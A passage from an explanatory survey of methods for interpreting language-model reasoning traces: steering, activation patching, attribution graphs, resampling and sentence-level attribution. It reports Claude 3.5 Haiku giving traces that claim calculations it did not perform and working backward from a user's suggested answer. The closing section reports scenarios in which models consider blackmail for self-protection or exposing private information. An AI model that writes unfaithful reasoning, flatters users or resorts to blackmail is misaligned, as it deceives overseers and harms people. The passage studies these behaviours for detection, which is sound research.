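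Strong pushes are a sensible way to get a visible effect, but they weaken the inference further, because a model may respond to a large disturbance through mechanisms it seldom uses otherwise. Galichin and colleagues added twice a feature's recorded maximum to any activity already there, so the hidden states went beyond anything they had observed in normal use. Venhoff and colleagues made their vectors as long as the average hidden state. Fang and colleagues began with a high strength and lowered it until the model stopped repeating itself.

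Better scores under steering aren't conclusive either. Ma and colleagues argue that steering results are a poor guide whether scores rise or fall, since a feature for "wait" can improve scores by making the model write the word. In a small test, they amplified three of their features in a Gemma model, and accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They describe the effects of steering as minimal changes or losses, but the largest drop, about 24 points, is not minimal.

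Suppressing a feature tests whether the model needs it. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Lu, Chang and Wu (2026) suppressed the three features with the highest total activity in a distilled Qwen model, one at a time, while it wrote its trace. Both the reasoning and the mathematical formatting deteriorated. Suppressing one of the features also made the output longer and more repetitive, with more remarks about the model's own thinking. Features this active may support many functions at once, so the damage from suppressing them is weak evidence about what selects the next step.

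To identify what normally triggers backtracking, researchers would have to begin with unsteered runs. Suppose a model often writes "Wait" a few lines after an arithmetic slip. The candidate direction should be more active just before "Wait" than at similar points where the model carries on, and it should predict the switch better than the text alone does. Copying only that component from one run to another, at its natural strength, should change how often the model backtracks. Correcting the slip should lower the activity and make backtracking less frequent, which would connect the direction to a cause in the trace. Subtracting a vector, as Venhoff and colleagues did, covers only part of this, because a large enough subtraction could suppress backtracking whatever had triggered it. To work out how the network gets from the slip to the direction, researchers need to follow the computation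 inside a single step, using other tools such as attribution graphs.

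## How the network computes a single step

Suppose a trace contains the line "36 + 59 = 95". The trace shows the two numbers and their sum, but not how the network computed the sum in a single pass through its layers.

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information held at each token separately. In the sum 36 + 59, attention brings information about both numbers to the equals sign, and the MLPs there combine it. To explain the step, researchers have to find out what information attention copies and how the MLPs transform it.

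### Swapping hidden states between two runs

Activation patching tests whether a particular hidden state matters for an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides a good pair of prompts for this test. The paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If the prompt names Oakland instead of Dallas, the model should answer "Sacramento".

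The experimenter runs the Oakland prompt and saves its hidden states. She then runs the Dallas prompt, but at one chosen layer and token she replaces the hidden state with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual, and she measures

effect = p(Sacramento | Dallas prompt, patched) − p(Sacramento | Dallas prompt)

A large effect means the hidden state at that place contains information that differs between the runs and that the network uses for its answer. The prompts should match token for token apart from the city, because otherwise the patch also transfers unrelated differences.

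How much we learn from a patch depends on where we make it. Patching the city's name before the first layer is the same as changing the word, and patching the last token after the top layer just copies the finished answer. Both would produce "Sacramento", but we would learn nothing about how the network computes it. The informative patches are in between, where the network may have worked out the state but not yet the capital.

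A hidden state contains many things at once, so Lindsey and colleagues swapped only part of it. They identified features for Texas in the Dallas run and for California in the Oakland run. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas run and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the network goes from city to state to capital. They also found direct links from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

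The same kind of swap can test for a plan. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. The result shows that the model used the early information, which a probe's success would not show. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

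### Patching features in small models

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), patched features between a prompt that encourages step-by-step reasoning and one that doesn't. They gave two small models the same GSM8K word problems, once after three worked examples (CoT) and once alone (NoCoT). At the last token of the prompt, in layer 2, they split the hidden state into features h with a sparse autoencoder. They then copied a chosen set of features S from one run into the other:

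h_patch = h_CoT for the features in S, and h_NoCoT for the rest

After converting the features back into a hidden state, they let the model continue and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer:

Δ log P = log P_patched(answer) − log P_baseline(answer)

In Pythia-2.8B, copying the 20 features that differed most between the runs usually made the right answer more probable. In one setting, copying just two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller Pythia-70M, the effects varied widely and were often harmful. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting improves the faithfulness of reasoning, but only in sufficiently large models.

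Their control experiment makes this hard to accept. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the top-ranked ones, with an improvement from 1.2 to 4.3 in their example. They infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But they describe drawing the random features from the whole dictionary, which has more than 10,000 entries. Most of these are presumably inactive in both runs, and copying one inactive feature over another changes nothing. Some of the gain may therefore come from passing the hidden state through the autoencoder. They could test this by passing it through without copying any features. They also trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of prompt, so the swap makes sense only if each feature number means the same thing in both runs.

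Even a clean result would explain little about how a model computes a step, because the model hasn't written any steps yet at the last token of the prompt. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't trace effects through the reasoning process.

### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

To use patching, an experimenter has to know what to patch. An attribution graph supplies candidates by estimating which features contributed to a token and how they affected one another.

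The MLPs are the main obstacle to building one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a readable feature usually combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, which makes it hard to trace one feature's effect on another through an MLP. To get around this, they used transcoders, which receive an MLP's input and imitate its output using only a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, rebuilds the hidden state it receives.

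Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If xˡ is the hidden state at layer l, the feature strengths aˡ and the imitated MLP output ŷˡ are

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec^(k→l) aᵏ, summed over layers k = 1 to l

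JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

where yˡ is the real MLP output. As with a sparse autoencoder, the first sum (over layers) penalises errors and the second (over the features in all layers) penalises activity. Because tanh levels off, making an already strong feature stronger costs almost nothing, so training mainly reduces the number of active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

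### From features to a graph

Even a good transcoder makes errors, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues add the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs as "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that normalise the network's hidden states, keeping both at their values from the original run. The resulting substitute gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.

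The graph has a node for every active feature, and the same feature gets a separate node at each token where it is active. There are also nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible next tokens. With attention and scaling frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The link from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ d_s,lᵀ J_l e_t, summed over the layers from s up to just before t

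Here a_s is the source's strength, d_s,l is the vector it writes at layer l, and e_t is the vector with which the target reads its input. J_l describes how the frozen network carries a signal from the source's token at layer l to the target. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links:

h_t = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

Suppose one feature detects a number ending in 6, another detects a number ending in 9, and a third responds to the combination. If the feature for 6 has a strength of 2 and its connection to the third feature has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. If the feature for 9 contributes 2 and everything else contributes −1, the total is 4. This is above the third feature's threshold of 3.5, so the feature is active, but it would switch off if either number ended differently.

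About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes and links with little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links can remain, so people label each feature by looking at when it is active and which words it promotes, and group features that play similar roles.

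The finished graph is a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the real model, usually by reversing the sign of their activity, and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

A person adding these numbers on paper would add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. The graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several calculations running in parallel. One path computes the last digit, using a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Others estimate the sum from the approximate sizes of the inputs, with features for sums near 92. Late in the network, the last digit and the estimate combine into features for a sum of 95.

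The combination feature for 6 and 9 is needed because of how features add up their inputs. Imagine a feature that detects any sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Each number makes its own separate contribution to h, so

h(1 + 4) + h(2 + 3) = h(1 + 3) + h(2 + 4)

If the feature is active for both pairs on the left, at least one pair on the right must also exceed the threshold and activate it, even though those pairs add up to 4 and 6, not 5. So a feature that detects every pair that adds up to 5, and no others, needs an intermediate step.

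Interventions mostly supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path was disrupted, the size estimate stayed largely intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the feature for 9, the model answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The evidence that there are two separate paths is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of what a damaged path produces.

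### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare what the model wrote in its trace with how it had computed the step. In one case, the model had to compute the square root of 64. The graph showed that it computed the answer, 8, from the problem, as described in the trace.

In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't readily calculate. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary, notes that the model's trace described using a calculator. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the model seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method may miss some of the computation. The model might, for instance, favour digits that are common among cosines.

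The model then received the same cosine problem, along with a person's claim to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, the model divided the suggested 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine. The trace presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation, then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. If the cosine's argument is in radians, the real value is about 0.755, so a check to one decimal place would have found nothing wrong.

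Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the trace consistently ended on the new one. In the square-root problem, the model still found 8 regardless of the suggested answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself.

Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can act through the chain, and the graph shows how. A mistake test would probably not expose the problem, because the last step, 5 × 0.8 = 4, is valid, and changing 0.8 to 0.6 might well change the answer to 3.

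The researchers chose these three examples and had a good idea of what they would find. They couldn't explain why the model used the person's suggestion at all. They suspect that features related to flattery or to using hints are involved, but their graphs don't show a mechanism.

### Predicting a wrong step from its graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across many graphs. They trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* to build a graph for each step of the model's traces. They summarised each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, their strengths and influence, the layers they were in, and how densely they were linked. They then used an ordinary classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step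 was correct.

The tests used true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. The table gives the classifier's AUC for separating incorrect steps from correct ones, and the share of correct steps it wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the errors.

| Task | Best other method | Graph classifier | Graph classifier, best result after training on one other task | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
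|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.696 | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.570 | 79.6% |

The other methods included probes on the step's average hidden state, which scored at most 0.560 on any task, so the graphs provided information about errors that those probes missed. Most of this information did not come from the shape of the graph. On arithmetic, removing the statistics about how features were connected lowered the AUC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those about feature strengths and influence lowered it to 0.883.

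The classifier would be hard to use as an error detector. Only about two in 1,000 true-or-false steps were incorrect, and catching 95% of the errors would mean flagging about 790 correct steps in every 1,000. The classifier also did much worse on a task it wasn't trained on, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different patterns in different tasks. A single classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K but scored only 0.652 on true-or-false expressions.

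The GSM8K labels came from a larger Llama model, and the researchers checked many of them by hand. For the other two tasks, they kept a label only if a program and the larger model gave the same label. In a sample from those two tasks, human annotators agreed with the model's labels 84.1% of the time, and most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake. The researchers therefore dropped everything after the first incorrect step in each trace.

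In one case, the researchers used the correctness score as a starting point for finding how the model went wrong, which the score itself doesn't explain. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 instead of adding 7 first, and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication. In the step's graph, the researchers found a very active last-layer feature that they associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

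This shows that the feature helped cause the multiplication, but not why it became active too early. Like the last-layer features that Fang and colleagues steered, it may do little more than change what the model writes next. Zhao and colleagues ran their analysis on the version of Llama with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the repair may not work in the original model.

### Comparing the text of a step with its circuit

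The classifier predicts correctness, not faithfulness. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a method that tries to detect unfaithful traces by comparing each sentence of a trace with a graph of the computation behind it.

Tracing every token would take too much computation, so the method selects a few tokens per sentence. It first discards tokens that the model predicted with little uncertainty. It then replaces each remaining token, has the model regenerate the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. The tokens with the largest effects go into the sentence's attribution graph.

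A small neural network compresses each sentence's graph into a vector. To represent the text, the method averages the hidden states of the sentence's tokens at layer 15 and converts the result to the same format. The whole trace then has two summary graphs, one internal and one external, with a node for each sentence. Links connect each sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors. The score is the distance between the two graphs:

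FGW = min over π of Σ [α(A₁(i,j) − A₂(k,l))² + (1 − α)‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] π(i,k) π(j,l)

X contains the sentence vectors and A the link weights. The matching π pairs sentences in one graph with sentences in the other to minimize the total difference, and α sets how much the links count compared with the vectors. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the method labels the trace unfaithful.

The method agreed with human labels 69% to 78% of the time on four sets of traces from FaithCoT-Bench. A language model that judged only the text scored 52.9% to 73.7%. The method's results for algebra and biology are slightly uncertain because the paper's main table and ablation table list them in opposite columns. The graph classifier from Zhao and colleagues, retrained for this purpose, scored 68.0% on factual questions and 63.0% on algebra, and ran out of memory on the other two sets.

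The external graph also comes from the model's hidden states, so the method compares two summaries of the same network. Training pulls the two graphs together for traces that people labelled faithful and pushes them apart for the others. A large distance therefore shows that a trace resembles those the annotators rejected, and they judged traces by visible signs. This would also explain why the method transferred poorly to or from algebra, where F1 (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms) was usually less than half of what training on the target task achieved. The method may be useful for detecting unfaithful traces, but it cannot show what computation the model performed instead of the one it wrote down.

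### What an attribution graph can miss

Adding the error nodes makes the substitute match the real model on one prompt, but the two may still compute the same output differently. Without these corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. The test was harder than average because they had picked prompts where the original was right but not very confident. Error nodes have no incoming links, so the explanation stops wherever an important path leads to one.

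The penalty on activity can also distort the graph. If the real network computes B from A and then C from B, a cross-layer transcoder may be able to use fewer features by producing both B and C directly from A. The graph would then show C coming straight from A. Interventions on the real model can expose some of these mistakes, but some apparent confirmations aren't evidence. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their procedure guarantees the predicted direct effects on features in the layers where they hold the change in place, so they give the most weight to changes in what the model writes.

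The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs covered only a small part of the mechanism.

The labels depend on judgement. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example normally responds to law and government in Texas, so "Texas" describes its role in that prompt better than its general meaning. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automated the labelling for groups of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, instead of transcoder features. One language model described what activates each group and which words the group promotes, and another predicted the group's behaviour from the description alone. On a version of the capitals task, the predictions for what activates a group had an average correlation with the real values of 0.774 using the automatic descriptions and 0.779 using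 human ones. For the words the groups promote, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.812 compared with 0.648.

So automatic labels can be about as informative as human ones, at least on this well-studied task. Arora and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of labeling features, which is to look at the text immediately around the tokens where a feature is most active. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the cause lay further back in the text.

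The graph's most serious gap for explaining a reasoning step is that it doesn't explain attention. It shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why, because the attention patterns are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when the 18-layer model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt supplied the N, and the model completed it with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, probably because it mainly affected which tokens the model attended to. Their interventions couldn't reveal such effects either, because they also kept the attention patterns fixed.

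The same problem could occur with the loan model. Suppose the surname Yusuf makes the network attend more to how long the applicant has held her job. The graph for the job rule would show strong links from her two years of employment but might show none from her name, even though her name was the reason the network attended to her employment.

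## How earlier sentences influence later ones

Once a model has written a sentence, that sentence is part of its input. If the loan model writes "She has been in this job for only two years", it probably becomes more likely to use the job rule, whatever led it to write the sentence. Researchers can study this influence by changing the text and running the model again, without tracing anything inside the network.

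### Rerunning the model from one point

In resampling, an experimenter stops a trace at any point and has the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations that end in a given answer estimates how likely that answer was at that point. Comparing the estimates before and after a piece of text shows how much that text changed the answer's likelihood.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for single tokens, using GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. They started from one response by the model. At each position t, they tried every token w that the model had given a high enough probability, and sampled a batch of continuations from each. If o(t,w) is the distribution of final answers after token w, the distribution at position t is

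o(t) = Σ p(w | earlier text) × o(t,w), summed over the tokens w

Suppose someone asks the model who the British head of state is, and the model begins by writing what year it is. It writes "2021" with probability 0.3 and "2024" with probability 0.7. It then answers "Queen Elizabeth" 90% of the time after "2021" and 5% of the time after "2024". Before the model writes the year, the probability of "Queen Elizabeth" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.31. If it writes "2021", the probability rises to 0.9. Bigelow and colleagues call a token with such a large effect a forking token.

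Bigelow and colleagues found many forking tokens. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most probable until the 34th token, when the distribution suddenly shifted to another actress, Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at words with little meaning, such as a choice between "that" and "who", and even at punctuation marks. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model has no planned answer and in effect decides while sampling. But the same shifts would appear if the model had a weak preference that a small change in wording could overturn.

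### Thought anchors

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to whole sentences. They used a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters and chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

To measure the importance of a sentence S, they sampled 100 continuations that kept S and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence T in its place. T often means the same as S, which would hide the effect, so they used only the continuations in which T was sufficiently different in meaning. The counterfactual importance of S is

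importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, managing uncertainty (which includes backtracking), consolidating results, checking, and stating the final answer. Computing was the most common type (32.7%), but planning sentences (15.5%) and uncertainty sentences (14.0%) had higher counterfactual importance than computing or fact-recall sentences. They call the sentences with outsized importance thought anchors.

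Forced answering gave a different ranking, with computing sentences at the top. The two results are compatible because a model that must answer immediately benefits from having just done the calculation. If it can keep writing, it will usually do a calculation it has already planned, so removing one computing sentence changes little.

One trace shows the difference. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. This is wrong, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations reaching the right answer falls. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs 19 bits. Forced answering misses the importance of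 sentence 13, because the model cannot give the right answer at that point. Bogdan and Macar warn in *Thought Anchors*, a post that summarises the paper, that people who simply read a trace will often overlook its most important sentences.

The researchers ranked eight types of sentence using only twenty traces, and they chose problems on which the outcome was uncertain. On problems the model nearly always solves, few sentences could change the answer.

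### Value and advantage

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't show whether a step made the eventual answer more or less likely. It can also be large for irrelevant reasons. Suppose a step leaves the right answer's probability at 0.5 but changes the probabilities of two wrong answers from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.4. The divergence is then about 0.42.

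They use two quantities from reinforcement learning instead. Let s be the prompt and all the steps so far, and a the next step. The value V(s) is the probability that a continuation from s reaches a chosen outcome. The advantage of the step is the value after it minus the value before it:

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

The chosen outcome can be the correct answer or the answer the trace ended on. Du and colleagues mostly use the second, which they call self-advantage, because it measures what led the model to its own answer, right or wrong.

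The value after one step is the value before the next, so the advantages of all the steps in a trace add up to the final value minus the initial one. If a model has a 90% chance of reaching its eventual answer before it writes anything, its steps can raise that chance by at most 10 points overall, although some may lower it and others restore it.

A step can therefore be necessary and still have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that reliably evaluates true-or-false expressions. The answer may depend on a step that works out part of the expression, but the model was going to write that step anyway, so the value was already high before it did. Advantage measures what this particular sample contributed compared with what the model would have written on average. The same step could still have high counterfactual importance, because that measure compares it with different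 steps.

Du and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 30 problems from each of six mathematics collections. They used ten responses per problem and sampled 50 continuations at every step. They tested the models' thinking mode, which produces much longer traces, only on the smallest model and three of the collections, and turned it off otherwise.

Fifty continuations are too few to judge a step by itself. When the value is near 0.5, comparing two sets of 50 can reliably detect a change of about 0.28, and detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations per step. To get around this, the researchers assume that the value stays constant over stretches of the trace and changes in jumps. An algorithm called PELT divides the trace into such stretches by minimising

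misfit of the stretches + λ × number of boundaries

They set λ so that the algorithm would find a boundary in at most 2% of simulated traces whose value never changed. A stretch of 25 steps combines 1,250 continuations, which is enough to detect small jumps. They call a step consequential if it lies at a boundary, the probability that the value jumped by more than 0.1 is at least 95%, and the jump can be localized to that one step. Of the 17,310 boundaries, 7,563 met the other two conditions.

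The method can mistake a gradual change for a single decisive step. In simulations where the value climbed steadily over five steps, it labelled some step consequential 81% of the time. Signs of such climbs appeared in 4.2% to 13.0% of real traces, depending on the model.

### Two self-checks

In a trace on a competition geometry problem, the model twice writes that it may have made a mistake. The first time, it writes that there may be an error in the problem setup and that it will check again. Eighty-five steps later, it writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong. A reader would have little reason to think one check mattered more than the other.

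The first check did not change the probability of the model's final answer, so its advantage was zero. The second raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%:

A = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

About 26 of the 50 continuations sampled before the step had matching answers, compared with about 47 of the 50 sampled after it. The standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

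The second check led the model to a sign error in the position of the point. It probably helped that this check named a specific place to look, which the first did not. About half the continuations from just before the second check (52%) reached the same answer, by this route or another. The experiment doesn't show what made the model suspect point A.

Consequential steps were rare, at about 2% of all steps for the smallest model without thinking mode. In its correct responses, steps that managed uncertainty or checked work were most often consequential, which partly agrees with Bogdan and colleagues' results. With thinking mode on, the steps most often consequential were those that computed or managed uncertainty, so the low ranking of computation in *Thought Anchors* may not hold generally. In wrong responses, steps that stated the final answer were most often consequential. Du and colleagues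 infer that the model without thinking mode often makes up a wrong answer at the very end.

### Likely to succeed from the first step

Du and colleagues also classified whole traces by how the probability of a correct answer changed. In one group, more than half of the continuations were correct from the first step onwards. This group made up 24% of the smallest model's responses without thinking mode and 61% with it. Without thinking mode, increasing the model's size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raised the group's share from 25% to 39%, and the share of responses that were never likely to be correct fell by almost the same amount. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode and size help because "more problems are effectively solved before the response begins", not because more responses recover partway through.

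Each continuation from the first step contains a full trace, so a high value there means that the model will probably solve the problem if it is allowed to write, not that it already has the answer. A model that reliably counts through a long sequence of digits would have a high value from the start, even though the probes described earlier found no readable answer until the counting was done. The 61% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded thinking traces with more than 600 steps, and the longest traces probably came from the hardest problems.

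Models were committed to their wrong answers from the start in only 1% to 3% of wrong responses without thinking mode and 12.4% with it. The thinking model moved towards its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%.

A hint in the prompt can remove most of this movement. Du and colleagues gave the thinking model 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a hint favouring one side. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of the traces without the hint and 15% of those with it. The hint made the outcome nearly certain before the model wrote anything, which an ordinary hint test would not have revealed.

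### Can a reader find the steps that mattered?

Many researchers use language models to judge individual reasoning steps. To test such judges, Du and colleagues had four Qwen models read the smallest model's traces and rate the advantage of every step. They scored the ratings by how well these ranked the rare consequential steps above the rest. Random ratings would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the labels come from limited samples, so the researchers estimated a realistic ceiling by scoring one half of the continuations against labels from the other half.

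The larger judges did better than chance, but even the best, with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of the ceiling on the main test. Training the models on measured values helped. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with right answers, where the ceiling was 0.51 to 0.64. Part of their success on wrong responses may come from simply picking the step that states the answer, which is often the consequential one.

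Du and colleagues suggest that the text may contain little usable information about which steps matter. That depends on whether the reader also has the model. A reader with both can estimate a step's advantage as precisely as they like by resampling. The judges have only the text, and they can't tell from it what else the model was likely to write.

### Scoring the links within one trace

Resampling produces new traces and averages over them. To find out what a sentence in a particular trace depended on, researchers can instead keep the trace fixed, remove an earlier sentence, and recalculate the probability of the sentence in question. This also takes much less compute, because the model only has to process existing text.

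Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present a method of this kind called AttriCoT. They divide the question and the response into units, such as sentences. For each unit t of the response, they model the average log-probability of its tokens as a sum of contributions from the earlier units:

log-probability of unit t = γ_t + Σ β_(i,t) × present(i), summed over earlier units i

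Here present(i) is 1 if unit i is in the text and 0 if the experimenter has removed it. A set of equations like this, one for each unit, is a structural causal model. AttriCoT removes each unit in turn, records how the log-probabilities of all later units change, and fits the weights β by linear regression. If removing a sentence lowers the average log-probability of a later one from −0.2 to −1.1, the weight between them is about 0.9.

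The sum cannot represent redundancy. Suppose the Huhulian trace had stated twice that 0.24 × 0.3 is 0.072. Removing either statement would hardly affect the final 7.2%, because the other would remain. Both would therefore get a weight near zero, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

CAGE, from Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, traces influence back to the prompt through the intermediate text. Its graphs connect tokens or sentences, unlike the attribution graphs in the previous section, which connect features inside the network. CAGE takes scores for direct influence from any existing method, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1. If the matrix A contains these direct influences, the total influence along all paths is

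A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and each higher power adds paths with one more link. Suppose an answer gets 0.2 of its influence directly from the first sentence of the prompt and 0.8 from an intermediate step, and that this step depends equally on the prompt's first and second sentences. The first sentence then has a total influence of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the second has 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A method that counted only direct influence would give the second sentence nothing.

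Setting negative scores to zero keeps the totals stable, but it removes every case where one sentence made another less likely. A remark that casts doubt on the answer 20 may matter because it lowers the probability that the model will write 20 again. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

The two methods were also tested differently. For AttriCoT, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the earlier units, in order of estimated importance, and measured how far the log-probability of the later unit fell. A better ranking should produce a larger fall. On grade-school word problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher, depending on the model, than the better version of a competing method from *Thought Anchors*, and far higher than language models that ranked the units by reading them. The test favours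 AttriCoT to some extent, because AttriCoT also computes its weights by removing text and measuring log-probability, whereas the *Thought Anchors* method measures changes in the whole distribution over tokens.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE only on influence from the prompt. In one test, they deleted prompt sentences in order of estimated importance and checked how quickly the probability of the output fell. Adding CAGE to an existing method improved the result in every comparison they report. In a second test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into word problems and checked whether each relevant sentence was assigned a roughly equal share of the influence. With four relevant sentences, an equal share is 25%, and anything from 12.5% to 37.5% counted. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But this test assumes that the model relied about equally on everything a good solution needs. If the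 model guessed the answer without using one of the relevant sentences, an accurate attribution would score lower.

### Edited sentences and resampled ones

AttriCoT deletes sentences, and the mistake tests described earlier rewrite them, so the model often has to continue from text it would never have produced. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters, using scenarios in which reasoning models decide whether to blackmail someone or expose private information. In the blackmail scenario, a model can threaten to reveal a man's affair, apparently to protect itself.

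The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage such behaviour, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some sentences were off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have written them at that point. The researchers wrote these by hand or took them from another model's trace or a different trace by the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model continue from the same point many times and selected a continuation that expressed the intended meaning. The table shows how the text right after the insertion changed, as a percentage of cases. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence without changing the plan.

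| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Exposure: no effect | Exposure: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 |

Off-policy and resampled sentences differed modestly in their immediate effects, especially on changes of plan in the blackmail scenario, but much more in their effects on the final decision. There, off-policy sentences had effects close to zero, while some resampled ones eliminated the behaviour. This suggests that the models often responded briefly to an off-policy sentence and then returned to their earlier plan. Macar and colleagues report that such sentences often fit badly with the surrounding text and that the models ignored or overrode them.

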